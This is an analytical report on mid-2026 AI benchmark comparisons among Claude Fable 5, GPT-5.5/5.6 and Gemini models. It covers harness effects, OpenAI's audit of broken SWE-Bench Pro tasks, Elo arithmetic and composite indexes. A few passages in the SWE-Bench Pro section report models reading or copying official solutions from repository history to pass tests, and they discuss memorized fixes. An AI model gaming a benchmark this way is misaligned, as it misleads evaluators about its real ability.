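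That leaves at most 418 problems without a known fault. A score of 95% means about 475 solved, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. Skill at guessing what a project's maintainers wanted could explain some of this, and so could memorization of the official fixes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some of these fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. Anthropic says it screens its results for memorization, but the difference between 80.6% and 95% may partly reflect what was in each model's training data.

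### Who computed which score

Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a short methods note for Gemini 3.5 Flash, explains where the numbers in Google's card come from. On Terminal-Bench, Google computed the scores of its two Flash models itself and copied the rest from the public leaderboard, using only entries for Terminus 2. On SWE-Bench Pro, it ran all the Gemini models itself, five times each, in an internal version of its Antigravity coding tool. For rival models on that test, it used the scores their developers had reported.

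Both the Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro rows are defensible comparisons. The Terminal-Bench row compares models in the same harness, which comes closer to isolating the model. The SWE-Bench Pro row uses each developer's preferred setup. That is closer to what a customer gets, provided the customer has the same tool, but Google used an internal version of its tool.

The models were also compared at different effort settings. For GPT-5.5 and the Claude models, Google used the developer's published score at the highest reasoning setting, or the best score it could find if there was none. It ran its own models with default sampling settings and counted a single attempt, with no voting among several answers. If anything, these differences favored the rivals.

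Google's choice of the Terminus 2 harness favored its own model. Gemini 3.5 Flash was only 2 points behind GPT-5.5 in that harness, but GPT-5.5 reached 83.4% with Codex. The leaderboard has no comparable entry for Gemini 3.5 Flash with any Google tool.

The leaderboard suggests that Google's coding tool was a problem as well as its model. GPT-5.5 scored 5.2 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, and the three Claude models scored 2.7 to 4.3 points higher in Claude Code. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.4 points higher and the older Gemini 3 Pro scored 8.1 points lower. Each entry's error margin is 2 to 3 points, about one standard error for 445 trials, so most of these differences could individually be luck. But all four rival models gained, and neither of Google's gained noticeably. If the June claim came from someone who had tried Gemini 3.5 Pro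 in a Google product, the product may have caused part of the weakness they saw.

Anthropic's figures show how much one model's score can vary with the test setup. For its Fable 5 system card, the company switched from the Terminus 2 harness to mini-SWE-agent because Terminus 2 ran out of time 2.7 times as often at one high effort setting. It also allowed each job up to three times the usual memory before stopping it. Under these conditions Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, compared with 78.9% in Claude Code and 74.6% in Terminus 2. That 8-point spread is much larger than the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 in either column of the table.

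Two testers can get different scores even when they use the same harness and effort. Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard, measured GPT-5.5 at 81% in mini-SWE-agent, and Anthropic measured it at 83%. OpenAI's July table lists the same model at 85.6%, while the table's figures for Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro match the public leaderboard. OpenAI apparently used its own, higher measurement for its own model and other people's measurements for its rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.7-point lead over Fable 5 in that table may therefore be slightly too large, but Vals AI independently measured Sol at 85.8% in Terminus 2, which is also well above the leaderboard's 80.4% for Fable 5.

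Fable 5's score partly reflects the work of Opus 4.8, which finished the job in the 20.9% of Anthropic's trials where a safety filter stopped Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives a much lower figure for ordinary use, under 5% of sessions. The difference is presumably because some command-line jobs resemble hacking. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, scored 88%. Fable 5's lower score is the relevant one for customers, but 88% is the better measure of how far Anthropic's technology was ahead of Google's in June. It would put the lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro at around 17 points instead of 12 or 13.

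By October the top seven entries on Vals AI's Terminal-Bench list were within 5 points of one another. The benchmark still separated good models from weak ones, but it was no longer much use for ranking the best ones.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Fable 5's most impressive lead was on SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended in February as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. After examining the test more closely, OpenAI argued in July that it was broken and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

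The audit began with an automated filter that checked the instructions, the tests and how models had failed on the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 twice. In one review, AI agents based on Codex ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the whole set. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task, first forming a view without the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI gives the overall figure as about 30%.

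It sorted the faults into four kinds:

- Tests that are too strict and reject solutions that work.
- Prompts that leave out something the hidden tests require.
- Tests that check too little and let unfinished work pass.
- Prompts that point the model toward the wrong behavior.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from a library catalog project, where the description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

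The first, second and fourth kinds of fault lower scores by making a task nearly impossible for a model that follows instructions, while the third raises them by making a task too easy. The engineers identified the third kind more often than any other, in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found it in only 4.1%. The true share may be higher, because a filter based on failures is poorly suited to finding tests that every model passes, and neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

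Fable 5 passed about 585 of the 731 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol about 472, a difference of 113. If OpenAI's count is right, only 482 to 531 of the tasks are sound, so a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 66% to 73%. Fable 5 scored above that range, so it must have passed at least 54 broken tasks if 531 are sound, and at least 103 if 482 are. GPT-5.6 Sol's 64.6% is just below the range, so in principle it could have solved nearly every sound task and almost no broken ones.

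The audit makes the size of Fable 5's lead uncertain, but it doesn't show that the lead was false. If both models passed the same number of broken tasks, the entire lead comes from the sound ones, and Fable 5 would be 21 to 23 points ahead on a test containing only those. If Fable 5 passed 113 more broken tasks than its rival, the two are level on the sound tasks. OpenAI could have narrowed this down by publishing each model's score on the tasks that survived the audit, but its article doesn't include those scores.

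How a model passes a broken task also matters. Passing a test that checks too little takes no special skill, but guessing an unstated requirement from the surrounding code is a real skill that programmers use every day. A model can also look up the answer. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the containers for SWE-Bench Pro include each project's full version history, with the official solution in it, and that Datacurve found Claude reading that solution on some tasks. Datacurve wants people to adopt DeepSWE, a competing benchmark, so it had a reason to look for this loophole, but the solution's presence in the files is a matter of fact. Whether Fable 5 used it in Anthropic's runs is unknown.

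OpenAI had an interest as well. It published the audit on 8 July, one day before it released GPT-5.6. In the results table OpenAI published with that release, GPT-5.6 scored 64.6% on this test and Fable 5 scored 80%. Willison, somewhat amused by the timing, suggested that the score might explain it.

The motive is real, but others had reached similar conclusions earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared the day after OpenAI's February recommendation, before Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 was released. Its author had checked 100 random tasks, with Claude's help, and begged readers not to switch. In one task, two of a program's operators, "is one of" and "is not one of", wrongly behaved the same way. The benchmark used tests from before the project fixed this bug, so a model that wrote the second operator correctly would fail. Most often, though, the author found tests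 that were too lenient. A commenter who had gone through the full set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

In mid-June the testing firm Artificial Analysis also replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index, because some models had copied solutions from the version history. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in the firm's tests, a little over half of what OpenAI had reported. After the change, GPT-5.5's index score rose from 65 to 76, one point below Fable 5 and three above Opus 4.8. OpenAI's complaint about the benchmark is thus well supported, regardless of its timing. A search found no public reply from Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, and the LessWrong commenter had received no answer after reporting the faults to the benchmark's maintainers.

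Fable 5 also beat GPT-5.5 on other tests, though these don't establish how it compares with GPT-5.6. On CursorBench, which the coding company Cursor runs in its own product, Fable 5 scored 72.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 64.3%. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, where the company Cognition grades code quality as well as whether the code works, they scored 29.3% and 5.7%. Anthropic repeats these results in its card and may have left out less flattering ones. Willison, who had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, thought it very competent but no better than Fable 5 at the complex programming he had been doing. This is one experienced user's impression, but it fits SWE-Bench Pro's ranking of the two models better than DeepSWE's.

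None of this does much to improve Google's position. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 396 tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, so it failed at least 86 sound tasks even if OpenAI's higher count of broken tasks is right and it failed every broken one. It trailed Fable 5 by 189 tasks. On the lower count, broken tasks could explain that whole gap only if Fable 5 passed at least 189 of the 200 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed at most 11, which is hard to believe. The move to DeepSWE closed most of the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic but left Google much further behind. On the revised index in OpenAI's July table, Gemini 3.1 Pro has 42.7 points and every other model has more than 70.

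### Front-end design and the card-reader drawing

Front-end work means building the part of a program that people see, such as a web page, a chart or a button. Unlike in the repository work above, the model often starts from nothing and writes one file, and voters, rather than hidden tests, judge the result. A model can produce excellent visual designs and still do poorly in a project with thousands of files.

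Fable 5 was ahead here too in June, but by less than its repository scores might suggest. Besides its 98-point Elo lead in Chatbot Arena's coding section, Doroshenko recorded three new first places on Design Arena, another site where visitors vote. These are the margins over the previous leader, with the win rate that the Elo formula predicts for each:

| Design Arena category | Fable 5 | Previous leader | Predicted win rate for Fable 5 |
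|---|---|---|---|
| Data visualization | 1,406 | Claude Opus 4.7, 1,338 | 60% |
| Websites | 1,364 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,341 | 53% |
| 3D | 1,383 | Kimi K2.6, 1,366 | 52% |

Voters would thus prefer the older model's website in nearly half of comparisons. No Google model led any of these categories just before Fable 5 arrived, but the margins were narrow enough that a good new model could quickly take the lead.

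On 7 July, 凤凰网科技 described a screenshot that an X user had posted the day before. The prompt asked for a minimalist SVG drawing of a card reader, seen at an angle. The user judged that Gemini 3.5 Pro had drawn it better than Fable 5 at its "high" effort setting, which is below the maximum. Two videos compared web interfaces by the two models, and the user preferred Gemini's design there as well. The article's headline presented these preferences as Gemini overtaking Fable 5 in some front-end tests.

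If the model really was Gemini 3.5 Pro, the drawing proves that it could produce at least one good SVG image, which a model with no ability at the task would be unlikely to do even once. But a single prompt is very weak evidence about which model is better. For example, if Gemini would win 64% of such comparisons as the stronger model and 36% as the weaker one, a single win is only 1.8 times as likely if it is the stronger model.

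Selection weakens even that, because people post the comparisons that surprise them and nobody knows how many prompts this user tried. In five independent attempts, the weaker model would win at least once 89% of the time and the stronger one more than 99%. A reader who sees only the best of five results can tell very little about which model produced it. The person who judged Gemini the winner also knew which model had made each drawing and was promoting Gemini's release.

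The screenshot is also consistent with Horsey's claim that the model was good at SVG drawing and weak at coding, because a card reader fits in a single short file. Showing that Gemini 3.5 Pro was better than Fable 5 even at drawing would have required a set of prompts fixed in advance and voters who didn't know which model made each picture. About 50 such votes would be enough to distinguish a model that wins 64% of the time from one that wins half the time.

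## Reasoning and long tasks: what the published results showed

Google trailed Anthropic on most tests of reasoning and long tasks in June 2026, but its record against OpenAI was mixed. Of Google's two latest public models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, was better at hard questions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May, was far better at professional jobs with many steps. Neither is therefore a good guide to how Gemini 3.5 Pro would have done.

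### Reasoning

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 academic questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, some with images. In the version compared here, models answer without tools such as web search, so their scores depend on both what they learned in training and how well they reason.

ARC-AGI-2 requires almost no knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and one unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The model must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize bases its official scores on about 120 unpublished puzzles, which makes it hard for developers to train on the answers.

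Google's model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash reports results on both tests for the leading models of May. The table below adds later Claude models and two smaller tests from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The smaller tests are a set of 71 mathematics problems that the MathArena project drew from recent research papers, and CritPt, a set of 70 research problems written by working physicists.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | ARC-AGI-2 | Research mathematics (MathArena) | CritPt |
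|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 77.1% | 64.8% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40.2% | 72.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 84.6% | 71.5% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9% | 75.8% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | – | 71.8% | 20.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Fable 5 with fewer safeguards) | 59.0% | – | 78.5% | 28.6% |

Flash scored below Google's older Pro model on both of the main tests. The gap on Humanity's Last Exam is about 105 questions, which is too large to be chance. The five-point gap on ARC-AGI-2 is only about six puzzles. That test is small enough that a score has a standard error of roughly four points, so the two models may be equally good at it.

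Model size probably explains much of the difference. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong guesses, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 23, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the test, has found that larger open-weight models generally know more. If the same holds for Google's models, a Flash model should do worse on an exam full of specialist facts. Google's models may still have been improving at reasoning, since Gemini 3.5 Flash more than doubled Gemini 3 Flash's score of 33.6% on ARC-AGI-2, where facts matter little.

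Google wasn't clearly behind OpenAI in reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 by three points on Humanity's Last Exam, but GPT-5.5 led slightly, 52.2% to 51.4%, when both could use tools. GPT-5.5 had a clearer lead on ARC-AGI-2, where its score also appears as 85.0%, a difference of less than one puzzle. Scores on this test were rising very fast. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1% in November, so Google had gained 46 points in three months, and a new model could easily have erased GPT-5.5's 7.5-point lead. OpenAI also led on the research tests, but they have so few problems that only the CritPt gap is large enough to be meaningful.

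Fable 5 is harder to compare because Anthropic's table gives a Humanity's Last Exam score only for Mythos 5. Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5 at 53%, more than seven points above Opus 4.8, which implies that Opus 4.8 scored under 46%. Opus 4.8 got 49.8% in Anthropic's own test, so Artificial Analysis's conditions were apparently tougher, and the difference between Fable 5's 53% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 44.4% probably understates Fable 5's lead.

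Fable 5 has no official ARC-AGI-2 score from June. Anthropic keeps every prompt sent to Fable 5 for 30 days as a precaution against misuse, and says it doesn't train on them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize declined to run the test because it didn't want Anthropic to store its unpublished puzzles. So neither model had an official score on the best-known test of abstract reasoning when Horsey wrote that Fable 5 was better at reasoning than Gemini 3.5 Pro.

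Fable 5 took the lead from Google on two other benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's February model, had held first place on AA-Omniscience until Fable 5 scored 40. It had also led SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions with traps in them, with 79.6% until the week of Horsey's article. Doroshenko recorded Fable 5's SimpleBench score of 81.9% on the day the article appeared.

### Professional work: GDPval-AA

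GDPval is OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations, and GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis's test based on 220 of them. In one task, the model acts as the sound technician for a touring band and has to produce a one-page stage plan that shows every amplifier, microphone and monitor, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The model has a command line and a web browser, and it submits finished files.

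Epoch AI explains that in OpenAI's original test, a specialist compares the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. Artificial Analysis instead has an AI judge compare models' submissions and pick the better one. Its ratings therefore rank the models but don't show how close any of them comes to professional quality. When the firm added the test to its intelligence index, the judge was Google's own Gemini 3 Pro, so bias against Google is unlikely to explain the low ratings of Google's models.

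The table shows ratings from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* of 3 June, plus Fable 5's from 9 June. Agents' Last Exam consists of much longer jobs, and its column gives each model's results with its developer's own coding tool.

| Model | GDPval-AA (Elo) | MCP Atlas (tool use) | Finance Agent v2 | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,314 | 78.2% | 43.0% | 15.8% |
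| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,656 | 83.6% | 57.9% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,769 | 75.3% | 51.8% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,753 | 79.1% | 51.5% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,890 | – | – | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,932 | – | – | 22.0% |

GPT-5.5 is 113 points ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash on GDPval-AA. Converting that gap into a win rate requires knowing the scale. Artificial Analysis computes what statisticians call Bradley–Terry ratings, which give each model a strength s such that

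P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

On the usual Elo scale, a model's rating is 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. With that scale, the Bradley–Terry model gives exactly the standard Elo formula. The constant, which Artificial Analysis set in June by fixing GPT-5.1 without reasoning at 1,000, doesn't affect win rates. Assuming that the firm's "Elo" follows the 400-point convention, Flash's expected win rate is

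1 / (1 + 10^(113/400)) = 1 / (1 + 1.92) ≈ 34%

Flash should therefore produce the better work in about one in three comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Each rating has a margin of error of about 30 points. Combined, these margins put the true gap between about 70 and 155 points, and Flash's win rate between 29% and 40%. GPT-5.5 was clearly better, but a customer who tried both on a single job would often have preferred Flash.

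By the same calculation, Flash would win 17% of comparisons with Fable 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro would win 7% against GPT-5.5 and 3% against Fable 5. Flash was rated 342 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger gap than the one between Flash and GPT-5.5, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro had the higher reasoning scores. At its lowest effort setting, Flash was still rated 126 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What "Opus 4.8 Fallback" means

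The label on Fable 5's rating of 1,932 includes a fallback because Opus 4.8 can answer requests that Fable 5's safety filters block. Anthropic's apps switch to Opus 4.8 automatically. Testers who use Anthropic's developer interface get a refusal by default, and must either count it as a failure or send the request to Opus 4.8. The label also includes "Adaptive Reasoning", which means that the model itself determines how long it reasons.

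When Fable 5's filters blocked a task, Artificial Analysis let Opus 4.8 try it. The rating therefore measures the service a customer receives, which combines Fable 5, its filters and a weaker substitute. The substitute had little effect on this test. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 handled 2% of tasks, or four or five of the 220. Opus 4.8's own rating was only 42 points lower, so if it performed at its usual standard on those tasks, the substitution lowered Fable 5's rating by about one point.

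The same choice greatly changes Fable 5's result on GPQA Diamond, a science test that Vals AI scored both ways. Fable 5 got 93.18% and came second with the fallback, but got 55.56% and came 94th when refusals counted as failures. The fallback matters less on Humanity's Last Exam, where Opus 4.8 took over on 9% of the questions. Fable 5 answered 48% of the remaining questions correctly if Opus 4.8 got all of its questions right, and 58% if Opus 4.8 got them all wrong. Even the lower figure is above Gemini 3.1 Pro's score.

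### Tool use: MCP Atlas

In Google's May table, Flash had the highest score on MCP Atlas. The benchmark is named after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets a model find and use outside tools such as a search engine or a database. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 tasks that use 220 real tools. For each task, a model sees between 6 and 37 tools and has to pick out the two to eight it needs without being told which. A typical solution takes about ten tool calls.

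An AI judge grades only the final answer, checking it against a list of facts that a correct answer must contain, nearly five on average. Each fact scores 1, 0.5 or 0, and the model passes if the average score is at least 0.75. If there are four required facts, an answer with three of them passes, but one with two complete facts and one half-right fact doesn't.

Flash's 83.6% was 4.5 points above Opus 4.7 and 8.3 above GPT-5.5. With 1,000 tasks, neither lead is likely to be due to chance. Google left out Meta's Muse Spark, which scored 82.2%, close enough that it and Flash may be tied. The main judge was a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Bandi and colleagues had two rival models grade the answers as well, individual scores moved by 2.1 to 4.6 points, but the ranking barely changed. They didn't include Flash in that check.

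The study also contains the best evidence of a Google weakness on tasks with many steps. When Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, it had most often stopped before gathering everything the answer needed. This accounted for 42.8% of its diagnosed failures, compared with 3.6% of GPT-5.5's and 3.8% of Opus 4.7's. Picking the wrong tool or misusing one was a smaller problem. A model that tends to stop early can do well on tasks of ten steps and badly on much longer ones. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 also tended to stop early, but their successors rarely failed this way, so a new Gemini model could well have improved too.

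### Agents' Last Exam

The longest tasks come from *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), which uses projects that professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks, in 55 fields from finance to visual effects. The model has up to five hours on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use. In most cases, a program checks the finished file against the expert's version. Only full marks count as a pass, and the researchers keep about 90% of the tasks private.

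Every model did badly. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the public tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 15.8%. With about 150 tasks, each score has a standard error of around three points, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 was too small to separate them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was probably behind both. Opus 4.8 had the same pass rate as Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though its GDPval-AA rating was 576 points higher.

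On partial credit, Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by roughly 10 points at each of the three difficulty levels. On the 38 hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 11.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.9%. Neither model fully passed any of these tasks in its developer's own tool, and nor did Fable 5. Part of Gemini's deficit on them came from Gemini CLI. When Sun and colleagues ran both models in the same harness, OpenClaw, Gemini rose to 3.1% and GPT-5.5 stayed at about 11%. The Gemini CLI run cost roughly $2,000 in usage fees, compared with less than $600 for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

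Fable 5's filters interfered here far more than on GDPval-AA. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, they stopped it on about 35% of tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those Opus 4.8 took over. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since a 35% share would give an overall rate of 21.0%, but they suggest that the filters lowered Fable 5's score by no more than a percentage point or two.

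This is also one of the few tests here with a result for GPT-5.6. In July OpenAI reported a score of 53.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 13.1 points above Fable 5, which implies 40.5 for Fable 5. Fable 5's score is almost double its June pass rate, so OpenAI was presumably reporting average marks with partial credit. The June marks support this, since they averaged 39.5% for Fable 5, 42.1% for GPT-5.5 and 31.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro over the three difficulty levels. On that scale, GPT-5.6 Sol was about 22 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's model from February. OpenAI's result is good evidence that GPT-5.6 was strong at long tasks.

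### Long documents

A long task fills a model's context window with earlier steps, documents and tool output, so the model also has to find the right passage among them. Google's card includes a test of this called MRCR. The model reads a very long conversation containing eight nearly identical requests and has to reproduce the reply to a specified one.

On conversations of up to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 94.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.9%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 77.3% and Opus 4.7 59.3%. Google ran this test itself for every model. At one million tokens, Gemini 3.5 Flash fell to 26.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 26.3%. Google gave no scores for rival models at that length because the test didn't fit in their context windows.

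Tech Times had reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro would have a context window of two million tokens. These results suggest that this would not be an advantage in itself, because Google's existing models could take in a million tokens but often failed to find what they needed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models seem to have had the same problem to different degrees. On GraphWalks, in which a model must trace links step by step through a huge network in its context, Mythos 5 scored 79.4% at one million tokens and GPT-5.5 scored 45.4%. Anthropic's table has no Gemini score for this test.

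### Where Google led

Google's models were most consistently strong at understanding images. MMMU-Pro tests this with university-level questions in 30 subjects that a model can answer only by understanding a picture, such as a diagram or a chart. Google measured Gemini 3.5 Flash at 83.6%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 at 81.2% and further ahead of Opus 4.7 at 75.2%. Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, also ranked Flash first, with 84%, and put Gemini 3.1 Pro second with 82%.

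The lead didn't extend to CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. Flash and GPT-5.5 both scored about 84% on it in May, and Mythos 5 scored 88.9% in June.

Google also led on some long professional tasks, which is harder to reconcile with Horsey's claim. On APEX-Agents-AA, whose tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, Flash was first with 47.1% and GPT-5.5 was second with 37.7%. Flash also beat GPT-5.5 by six points on Finance Agent v2, a test of financial analysis run by Vals AI. But on private tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, Flash scored only 0.8%, while GPT-5.5 scored 2.1% and Fable 5 scored 13.3%.

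### How well the June claim fits

Horsey's claim fits the comparison with Anthropic well. Fable 5 was ahead on every test above that has scores for both it and a Google model. The claim is too sweeping for OpenAI's public model, GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, and Flash beat GPT-5.5 on MCP Atlas, Finance Agent v2 and APEX-Agents-AA. GPT-5.6 was stronger than GPT-5.5, but no scores had been published by 11 June to show by how much.

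The fit is weak evidence that anyone had tested Gemini 3.5 Pro. A writer who had seen only the public leaderboards could have guessed that Google's next model would trail in reasoning, coding and long tasks and do well with images. A claim would point to inside knowledge only if it were right about something that couldn't have been guessed from the leaderboards.

Long tasks are the least convincing item on Horsey's list. Gemini 3.1 Pro was seriously weak at them, but by May Google had improved more on long tasks than in any other area, with a smaller model gaining 342 Elo points on GDPval-AA. Gemini 3.5 Pro may still have been poor at them, since a smaller model's gains don't automatically carry over to a larger one. But Horsey's description fits Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, better than the smaller model released three weeks before the article.

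## How observers read Google's position in June

By June 2026, Google's released models scored below the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on two widely used composite indexes. Some commentators concluded that the unreleased Gemini 3.5 Pro was also behind, and others concluded that Google as a company was losing the AI race. The indexes cover only models that people can test, so they are weak evidence about Gemini 3.5 Pro and even weaker evidence about the company as a whole.

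### The Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of a model's results on about ten tests, which the firm runs itself under the same conditions for every model. On 16 June Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1, with these weights:

| Part of the index | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional jobs | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 16% |
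| τ³-Bench Banking | Customer service with tools | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual recall | 8% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8% |
| GPQA | Science questions | 6% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 6% |
| CritPt | Research physics | 6% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Not guessing when the answer is unknown | 4% |

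The first three tests, in which the model works through many steps with tools, make up half of the index. GDPval-AA has the largest weight. Its result is an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis has to convert before averaging. In the November version of the index, the firm converted the rating from a similar test by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. If it did the same in June, Fable 5's rating of 1,818 counted as 65.9% and GPT-5.5's 1,531 as 51.6%, and GDPval-AA accounted for 2.9 points of Fable 5's 5-point lead.

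Most of the rankings people cited in early June came from version 4.0, which had easier tests and gave less weight to work with tools. The table shows both versions and the index of the research group Epoch AI. The version 4.0 scores come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a list dated 7 June, except Fable 5's, which Artificial Analysis published two days later.

| Model | Artificial Analysis v4.0 | Artificial Analysis v4.1 | Epoch's index (August copy) |
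|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | 161.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | – | – | 161.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 158.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 158.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.3 | – | 156.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | 155.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3 | About 50 | 154.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 51 | 152.7 |

When Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February, it led version 4.0 of the index with 57 points, four more than Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. It still had 57 on that version in June, but four newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI had passed it.

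Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 11 points in the change from version 4.0 to 4.1, presumably because of its poor results on long professional jobs. Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each lost about 5. Google's best model is therefore Gemini 3.1 Pro on 4.0 but Gemini 3.5 Flash on 4.1, and its distance from the top grew from about 8 points to about 10. However, Fable 5 was offline by then, and Opus 4.8, the best model that anyone could use, was only about 6 points ahead of Flash.

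### Fifth or eighth?

In mid-June, Google ranked fifth or eighth, depending on which of its models is counted. MEO Advisors listed each model once, at its best setting, and placed Gemini 3.1 Pro fourth and Gemini 3.5 Flash seventh. Adding Fable 5, which came out two days after that list, moves them to fifth and eighth. Both ranks are correct for version 4.0, but fifth is the one that applies to "Google's best model".

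Reasoning settings explain most of the other published ranks. Artificial Analysis often tests one model at several levels of effort. Willison, for example, listed its cost figures for GPT-5.5 at both "xhigh" and "medium". If each setting is listed separately, a strong rival can take two or three places above a Google model. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* put Flash "either fifth or seventh" in May for this reason, and Dataconomy's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists the same model, with the same 55.3 points, as tenth of 529 entries.

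Google was also fifth on version 4.1, this time with Flash. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gave 51 points, about one more than Flash had, to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu). The Next Web (2026) described GLM-5.2 as fourth overall, but that count probably leaves out older models their developers had already replaced. If Opus 4.7 lost as much on the new version as its successor did, it would have had about 52 points, and Google would have been sixth.

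Ranking by company avoids most of these problems. Google was third on version 4.0, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and fourth on version 4.1, once GLM-5.2 arrived.

### Epoch's index

Epoch AI's index draws on about forty benchmarks and doesn't average them. Epoch estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness a for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the published results. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

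1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's steepness determines how quickly scores rise for better models. This method can put two models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models link those benchmarks. GPT-5, from August 2025, has exactly 150 points on Epoch's scale.

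Doroshenko recorded Fable 5 taking first place on 16 June with 160.87 points, two more than GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of GPT-5.5 that uses more computation for each answer. By August, Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead. Google's position was clearer. In the August data, at least nine OpenAI and Anthropic models released by mid-June score higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google again ranked third by company.

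Epoch's intervals are wide, running from 152.5 to 163.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 158.2 to 169.2 for Fable 5. Their overlap doesn't mean the two models are equal. The intervals of the leading models all extend much further above the estimate than below it, which suggests that much of the uncertainty is shared and would move their scores together.

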